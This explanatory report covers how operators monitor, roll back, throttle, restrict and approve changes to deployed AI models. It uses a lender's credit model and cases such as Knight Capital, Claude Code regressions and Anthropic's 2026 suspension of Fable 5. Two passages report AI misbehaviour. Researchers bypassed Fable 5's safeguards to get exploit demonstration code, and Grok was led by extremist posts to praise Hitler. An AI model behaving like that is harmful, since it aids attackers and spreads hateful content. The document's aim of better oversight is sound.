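$\hat R$ is the error rate in the sample, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low at that check. If $U$ is at most 20%, the threshold in the experiments, the model keeps running and the system makes only minor adjustments, such as recalibrating its probabilities. If $U$ is higher, the system immediately hands cases to a fallback such as human review. It then schedules a rollback, or retraining if it has rolled back too recently.

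The order follows the assumed costs, which are 0.3 units for a handoff, 1.5 for a rollback and 12 for a retrain. These are results on tissue images from several hospitals:

| Policy | Total cost | Steps with error above 20% | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Drift2Act without the upper limit | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

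On two other image streams, Drift2Act exceeded the threshold once on one and never on the other. It looks far better against scheduled retraining than RAR did, but the two experiments scored the methods differently. RAR lost a point for every wrong prediction. Drift2Act's error rate covers only the cases the model still handles, so Drift2Act can lower that rate by passing difficult cases to people.

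It will also hand off many cases just because it has too little evidence. With $\delta$ at 3%, a sample of 500 adds about 13 percentage points to the observed error rate, so a model that is wrong 10% of the time would fail the check. A sample of 2,000 adds 7 points. This caution does little harm in the experiment, where the penalty for each handoff is only 0.3 units. But the lender would need many more staff if its system suddenly handed off 10,000 applications a day.

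The limit also applies only to cases whose outcomes are known, so a lender that waits for defaults would be checking its error rate from four months ago.

### Rollback on a robot arm

In both of these studies, the computer could always restore the old model. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested rollback on a simulated robot arm, where restoring the old software may not be enough. The arm had to grasp, align and place objects. After it switched to a new version of a skill, the researchers added problems such as sensor noise and delayed movements, and recorded whether a rollback returned the arm to a safe, working state.

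It did so in 79.6% of attempts, with 48 attempts in each of five runs. About one rollback in five failed, even though the system had checked in advance whether the arm could recover from each new version. The researchers estimate from records of the full system that the success rate would have been 58.3% without that check, but they did not rerun the experiment to test this.

In the paper's example of why the check matters, a new grasping skill succeeds more often, but it grips 40% harder and skips a step that aligns the hand with the object. Each grip stays within the safety limit, but recovery becomes less reliable because the rollback procedure relied on the alignment step. A company that tests only whether a new version works could easily miss this.

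Qin and colleagues also found that checking upgrades may have reduced task completion. The arm completed 67.4% of tasks with the full set of checks and 72.9% when every new version went live immediately, though a gap of this size could be due to chance. By the final round of upgrades, the rate of unsafe activations had reached 60% without the checks but was zero with them. These were simulations with faults the researchers planted, so the rates may not carry over to real robots.

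### When rollback fails or does harm

A rollback can fail without anyone noticing. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes two ways this happens. If the service that supplies the canary's measurements crashes, the release system may record the release as failed but leave the new version running. A rollback may also crash after another upgrade has changed the list of active versions, and the log may still record it as complete. The lender can guard against both by recording with each score the version that produced it and checking those records after a rollback.

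A change in data format can make the old version unusable. Suppose model 13's release starts storing income by source, while the software for model 12 expects a single total. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how Amazon avoids this problem by making such changes in two releases. After the first, every server can read both formats but still writes the old one. The second release switches the servers to writing the new format. If it goes wrong, Amazon can return to the first release, which can read both old and new records. It can't safely go back further, because earlier software can't read the new records.

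Deleting data is harder to reverse. freeCodeCamp's *How to manage blue green deployments on AWS ECS with database migrations* gives the example of dropping a database column. The lender should therefore keep the old income column until it is sure it will not need model 12 again.

An agent's memory creates a similar problem. If the lender's letter-writing assistant has saved a false note about a customer, restoring the old model leaves the note in place. Restoring yesterday's memory too would remove the false note, but also every correct note the assistant has saved since.

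A rollback also doesn't undo what a system has already done to other people. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run continuously, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and reversing outside effects such as payments or deletions is even rarer. In most of those systems, an agent that had acted on false information could not identify which decisions it needed to repair. *MMLA* (2026) recommends that a new version propose irreversible actions but leave a separately controlled program to decide whether to carry them out. At the lender, a new version of the assistant could draft refusal letters during its canary but not send them.

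Sadeghian and colleagues warn that an automatic rollback in areas such as credit or healthcare can, without anyone noticing, restore a model whose known faults were the reason for retraining. Suppose applicants with a credit score of 680 now default 7% of the time. Model 12 still predicts 4%, so the lender trained model 13 to correct this. If model 13 misinterprets the incomes of self-employed people, going back to model 12 removes that error but underprices loans to everyone with a score of 680. The lender would do better to keep model 13 for employed applicants and have staff decide the self-employed cases until developers fix the model.

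## How is a live model slowed, restricted or switched off?

Retraining can take the lender months, and even a rollback can take a day, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. The faulty model keeps making decisions in the meantime, but the lender can reduce the harm by limiting how much the model may do (throttling) or by switching it off.

### Limiting the rate of approvals

The usual way to cap a rate is a token bucket. Imagine a bucket that holds at most $b$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens an hour, with any overflow lost. Every action uses up one token. Over $t$ hours, the number of actions $N(t)$ can't exceed the tokens in a full bucket plus those that arrive later:

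$$N(t) \le b + rt$$

Suppose the lender's bucket holds 500 approvals and refills at 250 an hour. In four hours the model can approve at most $500 + 250 \times 4 = 1{,}500$ applications.

The reserve covers busy periods. If 1,000 people apply in a busy hour and the model approves 300, it uses 50 more tokens than arrive, so a full bucket lasts ten such hours. If a fault made the model approve everyone, the bucket would be empty in 40 minutes. Over four busy hours, the limit would hold approvals to 1,500 instead of 4,000.

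*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on network traffic, gives three options for data that arrives when the bucket is empty: delay it, drop it, or mark it and let it through. The lender could likewise hold the extra applications for staff, refuse them, or approve them and flag them for review. Holding them is best, because refusal would penalise people who qualify, and flagged loans would be paid out before anyone reviewed them.

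This bucket allows up to 6,500 approvals in a day, more than twice the usual 3,000. The lender can also require each approval to take a token from a second bucket. If that bucket holds 1,000 tokens and gains 140 an hour, it lowers the daily maximum to 4,360 and still leaves room for six busy hours. The lender should also limit the total amount lent, because 1,500 loans of $50,000 each would come to $75 million. None of these limits helps if the model wrongly refuses applicants, or if it approves the usual number but chooses the wrong applicants.

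### Stopping and restarting

A circuit breaker is software that stops sending work to a failing component. It has three states. While it is closed, work flows normally and the breaker counts failures. If it counts too many, it opens and sends all work to a fallback. After a set wait, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial cases through. It closes if they succeed and reopens if they don't.

A breaker with a single limit can switch back and forth when a measurement hovers near that limit. Say the lender stops the model when too many applications lack an income:

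| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes missing (%) | 2.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Stop above 5%, restart below 5% | On | Off | On | Off | On | On | On |
| Stop above 5%, restart below 3% | On | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

With one limit for both stopping and restarting, the model stops twice and restarts in hour 3 while the web form is still broken. With separate limits, it stops once and restarts only when the measurement is close to normal, but it is off for five hours instead of two.

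The lender can still count missing incomes while the model is off. But if the breaker opened because of the model's decisions, there are no new decisions to measure, so the lender needs trial cases or a shadow run. A handful of trials isn't enough. A model that still fails on 10% of cases has a 12% chance of passing 20 trials in a row, but only a 0.5% chance of passing 50. Missed payments appear too late to help with a quick restart.

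### Choosing a restriction

The lender has several options short of a shutdown, and the best one depends on the fault.

| Restriction | At the lender | A fault it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | 125 approvals an hour instead of 250 | Approvals have risen and nobody knows why |
| Smaller amounts | No automatic loans above $10,000 | Predicted risks may be too low |
| Fewer permitted actions | The letter-writing assistant may draft letters but not send them | The assistant has given wrong reasons |
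| Human approval | Staff confirm decisions on self-employed applicants | The model misreads one group's incomes |
| Fallback | Model 12 or fixed rules take over | Model 13 is faulty but its data are sound |
| Shutdown | Applications wait | The data are wrong and every substitute needs them |

Human approval is hard to apply to every decision. If each review takes ten minutes, checking 3,000 loan approvals a day takes 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight hours each. The lender would probably have to limit reviews to large loans or one group of applicants, since reviewers rushing through every case may simply accept the model's answer.

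A fallback also has to be independent of the fault. If a credit bureau sends wrong scores, model 12 will receive them too, but fixed rules based on income and debts won't use them. A working fallback may still not cover every user. When a supplier's model, GPT-5.3 Codex, returned errors in July 2026, GitHub (2026) automatically rerouted traffic but warned that some users could still get failed or interrupted responses.

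### When the safety check itself fails

Suppose the program that checks the lender's incoming data crashes. A system that fails open carries on without the check, and one that fails closed stops. (Confusingly, an open circuit breaker stops work, while a system that fails open lets it continue.)

For new loans, failing closed is usually better. Most applicants can wait a few hours, but the lender can't easily recover money from someone who should not have received a loan. The wait still needs a limit, because some people need the money urgently.

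When a safety check fails in medicine, the right response depends on what a shutdown would stop. If a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations fails, blocking every prescription could delay urgent treatment. The hospital should let doctors keep prescribing, warn them that the check is missing, and have pharmacists check prescriptions by hand. A model that changes drug doses without a doctor's approval should lose that ability when its safety check fails, and staff should take over the dosing.

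A customer-service assistant may need different settings for different tasks when its monitor is unavailable. It can keep answering questions about opening hours, but it should not issue refunds or change someone's address.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading offers a precedent for automatic limits. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market-access rule for brokers that connect directly to exchanges. These brokers must have controls that block orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The brokers must also review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

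The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On August 1, 2012, a fault in the router cost Knight over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had a function the company had stopped using in 2003. A signal meant for the new code switched that function on. The old function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion in shares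 it did not own. Its loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Yet the company knew how to build automatic stops, because one of its trading groups had them for some strategies.

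Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. The SEC found that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If they had disconnected the router first, the mistaken rollback would have lost no money. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

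The software that issues loans has to check the lender's token bucket before each approval. If the bucket only sent a message when it ran empty, it would have the same weakness as Knight's $2 million limit.

### Usage limits and budgets for agents

Companies that sell access to language models also use token buckets. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the limits for customers whose software calls its models. On the lowest standard tier, a customer can send Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, up to 4,000 requests a minute. Those requests can contain a total of 500,000 tokens of new input (here, tokens are pieces of words, not permissions to act), and the model can produce up to 100,000 tokens of output a minute. The customer can spend up to $500 a month.

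Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An agent stuck in a loop at the full rate would therefore cost $10 a minute and reach the monthly cap in 50 minutes. Everything else the lender runs through the same account would stop until next month, unless Anthropic raised the cap. The lender can avoid this by giving each agent its own workspace, a separate part of the account with a lower spending limit.

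The lender's software also has to recognise why a request failed. Anthropic returns the same type of error for a monthly cap as for a brief rate limit, with a code to tell them apart. Software that ignores the code may keep retrying for days when it should switch to a fallback.

A spending limit doesn't stop a harmful action that costs little. The letter-writing assistant could send someone's credit file to the wrong person for a few cents. Anthropic's separate limits for the agents it hosts, such as 300 requests a minute to create agents or sessions, also restrict only volume. The lender has to set its own limits on actions, for example by letting the assistant open only one customer's file for each letter.

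### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

AI developers can also restrict a model by subject. They use a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, to look for signs of misuse and send suspicious requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company rerouted suspected hacking requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. People doing legitimate security work could regain access by verifying their identity.

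With GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an extra safety check, which slowed the answer. An account that made many risky requests could face this check on every request for a while, even on unrelated subjects. Users could retry with a faster but less capable model, and OpenAI promised not to switch them without telling them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train competing models on its answers. At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and users received a notice. Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of those were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 involved serious misuse, a classifier that flagged 5% of sessions would flag 500 for every real case. Banning 500 users to stop one would be unreasonable, but giving them a somewhat weaker answer is easier to justify.

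Routing is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, so the developer has to retest the fallback after every upgrade. The notice matters to business customers too. If a supplier switched models without telling the lender, the lender might see the quality of its letters fall and waste days looking for a fault in its own prompts.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

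Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected security organisations. It switched off both models three days later.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's order of June 12 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was a letter requiring Anthropic to get an export license before giving them access. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A company can restrict a model for one group of users only if it has already built a way to identify them.

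The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models it tested could write an equivalent demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

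On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly 19 days after the order.

Users had no warning. Anthropic's other models still worked, so a business could switch to Opus 4.8, but only if its software allowed this and the older model was good enough for the task. Few businesses could have come to depend heavily on Fable 5 in three days. A sudden withdrawal after a year would do far more damage. Anthropic restored access through its own services first and could not give a date for those run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, and after that had to use credits.

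Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. The lender should take a simpler precaution by testing its letter-writing prompts in advance on a second model, preferably from another supplier, and keeping standard letters that staff can complete by hand.

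### Restricting too early or too late

Let $p$ be the probability that a suspected fault is real, $H$ the harm that an immediate restriction would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of the restriction if it isn't. Restricting the model is worthwhile when $pH > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose a day of unnecessary restrictions would cost the lender $40,000 in staff time and lost business, while a day's delay in dealing with a real fault would cost $360,000. The lender should then restrict the model once it thinks the chance of a real fault is above 10%. This policy would be right even if most of the restrictions turned out to be unnecessary. If the suspected fault is an awkward tone in some letters, the lender can investigate first because a delay would cost little.

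Anthropic applied similar reasoning to biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Without the block, it would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People with ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results got answers from a weaker model. In August the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no figure for those it misses, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up.

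The June withdrawal is harder to judge. If Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right, the order prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used one of those instead. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners, to score each method of bypassing safeguards on four criteria:

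- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

An agreed score would give companies and governments a better estimate of $H$ before they decide.

### Who should be able to stop a model?

For very fast systems, software has to make the first decision. At Knight's rate of loss, a five-minute meeting would have cost about $50 million. When harm builds up over hours or days, people can decide, but the lender should name them in advance and let them act alone. The credit analyst on duty should be able to restrict the model without asking a manager whose bonus depends on lending. A second person should have to approve a restart, because there will be pressure to resume before anyone has confirmed the repair.

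AI developers usually know their own models best and can act fastest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns incidents to response teams that can contain them, whether the first warning comes from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. But a developer loses revenue when it withdraws a model, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on other people, which is a good reason for a government to have the power to intervene.

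Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that the June order did not meet this standard, and warned that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. But officials may have intelligence they can't publish, and a full hearing could take too long in an emergency.

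A temporary power to stop a model would meet both concerns if officials had to show the developer their evidence and justify any extension within a few days. Anthropic says the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

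## What counts as a change to a model, and who approves it?

The lender would naturally record who switched a model off and why. Smaller adjustments often go unrecorded because nobody thinks of them as changes to the model, yet they can alter its decisions just as much.

### How behavior changes while the weights stay the same

A lender can change who gets a loan without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Say 10,000 people apply each day, and 3% of them have a predicted risk between 11% and 12%. If the lender lowers the cut-off from 12% to 11%, it refuses 300 more people a day, although every score is the same as before.

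The letter-writing assistant can change in more ways. A new line in its prompt asking for shorter letters might make it leave out one of the reasons for a refusal. If someone replaces a policy document it retrieves, the next letter may state a different rule. A routing change can send requests to a different model, and new serving software can alter the outputs of the same model, as Anthropic's compiler bug did in 2025. The supplier can also replace the model.

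CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, groups changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, its safeguards, and human oversight. Changes to oversight are easy to forget, but if the lender halves the number of staff who review large loans, each reviewer has half as much time per case and may miss more of the model's mistakes.

The lender could define a change as anything that might give the same application a different decision or letter. This would cover some work that looks unrelated to the model, such as the database permissions change that produced Cloudflare's oversized feature file.

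### A change record for the lender

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, gives a useful list of what a change record should contain in its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026). Under the report, a bank seeking approval for a change must describe it, give the reason, and state whether it corrects a known fault. The bank must also show who approved the change internally and when, how it affects the ranking of borrowers, and what independent reviewers found. The lender should add its release steps and a rollback plan to its own record.

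Here is a record for the pension problem, in which the model ignored pensions that retired applicants had entered under "other income".

| Entry | The lender's record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Count pensions as income, because the model is refusing retired people who could repay |
| What changes | Income feature, from version 4 to version 5; the debt ratio changes too, because it divides by income |
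| What stays the same | Model 13 and the 12% cut-off |
| Class | Major |
| Tests | Rescoring one week's 70,000 applications turns 210 refusals into approvals and no approvals into refusals; on past loans to retired borrowers, the new predictions match actual defaults more closely |
| Approver | Head of credit risk, after a review by a validator who did not work on the change |
| Release | One week in a shadow run, two weeks at 1% of traffic, then 50% |
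| Rollback | The analyst on duty restores version 4 of the income feature; loans already approved stand |

The record shows that the weights stay the same, so a log of model versions alone would not show this change. The record also alerts the reviewer to the debt ratio, which developers working on income could easily overlook.

### Risk classes and emergencies

If every change needed committee approval, staff would start making small changes without telling anyone. The lender can avoid this by matching the level of approval to the risk of the change. The 0.5% limit below is only an example.

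| Class | What belongs in it | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Changes that can't affect a decision or the content of a letter, such as a new font | Team leader |
| Ordinary | Changes that alter fewer than 0.5% of decisions when the lender rescores past applications, such as a routine retrain | A second developer and a validator |
| Major | Larger effects, a new or redefined input, a different type of model, or a new use | Head of credit risk, after independent validation |
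| Emergency | A restriction, or a return to an earlier version | The analyst on duty, with a review the next working day |

The pension fix changes only 0.3% of decisions, but it is a major change because it redefines an input. If changes were classified only by the share of decisions they alter, it would have been put in a lower class.

Tripwires need change control too. The EBA requires a bank to notify its supervisor before loosening the checks on its models, such as by removing a validation test or lowering a pass mark, but lets it report a stricter test afterwards. The lender could likewise require approval to raise its limit for missed first payments from 2.8% to 3.2%, but let the analyst lower the limit and report the change.

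Emergency powers should mostly cover restricting a model or restoring something that worked before. New code written under pressure can make matters worse, and at Knight Capital even removing code did. But sometimes an urgent addition helps, as when OpenAI added to GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night in 2025 and quickly reduced the harm. The lender could allow this kind of repair if a second person checks it, the assistant passes a short set of tests, and the change expires after five days unless it gets ordinary approval.

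### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the models.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. On April 7 the company reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

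Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. On March 26 Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, which would make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the program deleted reasoning on every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also stopped the program from reusing stored text, which is probably why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

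On April 16 Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed it on April 20. The two earlier changes had affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and this one also affected Opus 4.7.

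Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

Testing could not have settled the question of reasoning effort, because Anthropic knew about the loss of intelligence but misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested a public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

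The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed that the length limits had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation.

A drop of this size is hard to detect. If it means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, a team would need about 2,900 tasks for each version, according to the formula for comparing two versions of the lender's assistant. Ablation can also miss the effect of lines that work together. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing either one may change very little, so a team should also try removing related lines as a group. Anthropic said the length limits did their damage in combination with other prompt changes.

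The company has since introduced these controls:

- It runs a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of each line.
- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and told its developers to apply instructions meant for one model only to that model.
- More of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
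- Any change that might make the model less intelligent will get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When it tested the reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug if it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

A gradual release would probably have revealed the deletion bug only if Anthropic had compared resumed sessions separately.

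Outside accounts are harsher. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong. The head of one security firm said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. The firm tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks, so its figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 3%, which covers only the prompt line. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who wanted notice of every change to the system prompt. Another user pointed out that a person at the keyboard notices and corrects bad answers, but an automated process may carry on for several tasks before anyone notices.

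### Two prompt incidents at xAI

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had two serious failures in 2025 that did not involve new weights. In one, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt on May 14 that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company then began publishing its prompts so that the public could review each change.

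On July 7, an update to other code brought outdated instructions back into use, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. For 16 hours, the update made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

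Requiring a second person to approve every prompt edit is the obvious remedy for the May incident, but it might not have prevented the July one, because those instructions came in with a software update. To catch such changes, a company has to compare the full text the model receives before and after each software release.

### Pinned versions and supplier updates

A company that rents a language model can often choose between an alias and a pinned version. An alias is a name that the supplier can redirect to a newer model at any time. A pinned version is one fixed release, usually with a date or number in its name. If the lender uses an alias, its letters may change overnight. Pinning a version lets it test the next one in a shadow run and move when it is ready.

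Pinning a model usually keeps only its weights constant. The supplier can still change its serving software or its safety classifiers, and the 2025 bugs degraded models whose names stayed the same. Claude Code users who had selected Opus 4.6 kept the same model throughout spring 2026 and still got worse results. Anthropic says customers who called its models directly through its API were unaffected. These customers write their own prompts and decide how much of a conversation to send back. This gives them more control, but they also have to do more of the testing themselves.

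Pinned versions don't last forever, because suppliers retire old models. A pinned model also keeps its faults until the customer moves to a newer one. The lender can take some further precautions:

- Ask in the contract for advance notice of updates and retirements, and for a period in which both versions are available.
- Run the same 200 test cases every day. If the assistant normally gets 92% right, a fall of about six percentage points would stand out on the first day, but smaller ones need a larger set.

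CERRE finds that the EU's AI Act gives little guidance on how companies should tell each other about changes. The Act does require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering information and technical access. A buyer that is itself the provider of such a system could ask for the agreement to include notice of updates.

### Approval in advance for medical devices

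Medical regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to keep improving an approved device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), and a plan has three parts:

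1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells a model that reads chest X-rays of adults. Its plan might allow a yearly retrain with images from new scanners, provided the model still detects at least 90% of cases. Using the model on children would be a new use, which would need a new application. The FDA recommends that each plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025). Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) adds that a manufacturer that departs from its plan needs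 a new submission.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one data set, so that the model could not be tested on patients whose data it had learned from. They also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

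Plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices authorised that year, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA first issued its final guidance in December 2024, so use may have grown since. The count doesn't show how many manufacturers went on to make the planned changes, or whether patients benefited.

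*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA guidance asks for justified reference standards and test data that developers can't see, but sets no minimum standard for validating a language model used to judge updates. If a manufacturer tries 20 versions and releases the one the judge scores highest, that version may have scored highest because of the judge's mistakes. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way.

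### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The AI Act also gives companies a reason to plan changes early. Providers of high-risk systems must show that a system meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. They need a new assessment after a substantial modification. CERRE explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it does either of two things:

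- affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements
- changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system

A change planned in the first assessment therefore falls outside the definition. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) explicitly excludes such changes if the provider has also described them in the technical documentation. A European lender might plan quarterly retraining on the same inputs and set limits for accuracy and for differences between groups. A retrained model within those limits would probably not need a new assessment, but one that added applicants' bank transactions as an input might.

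In an example from CERRE, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion, adds their attendance records, and has it analyse videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model. In each case, much depends on which changes the provider anticipated in the first assessment, so providers have an incentive to describe future changes broadly. The FDA limits this incentive by asking for descriptions of a few specific changes.

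A planned update to one system can still harm another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one model estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm limits on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, as planned, and makes it more accurate. The ward model now receives scores on a different scale from those it was tested on, so its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it. The lender should likewise check every program that uses model 13's scores before recalibrating the model.

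If a provider gives an updated high-risk system to some users as a canary, regulators might treat this as a test or as the release of a modified system. The Act allows tests in real-world conditions, but it requires a registered plan and participants' informed consent.

Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the definition, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition. The periodic check is still a good idea, because ten updates that each change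 0.4% of decisions could together change 4%.

### How EU banks change approved models

EU banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, if their supervisor approves. The calculation multiplies each loan by a risk weight, and the total is the bank's risk-weighted exposure. A model that underestimates risk lets a bank hold too little capital, so supervisors also control changes. Under the EBA's new standards, changes fall into three classes:

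| Class | What puts a change in it | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A fundamental redesign, or a fall of at least 1.5% in the bank's total risk-weighted credit exposure or 15% in the part the model covers | Get approval first |
| Notified in advance | Listed changes such as a new weight for an input, or a fall of at least 5% in the part the model covers | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
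| Notified afterwards | Everything else | Report at least once a year |

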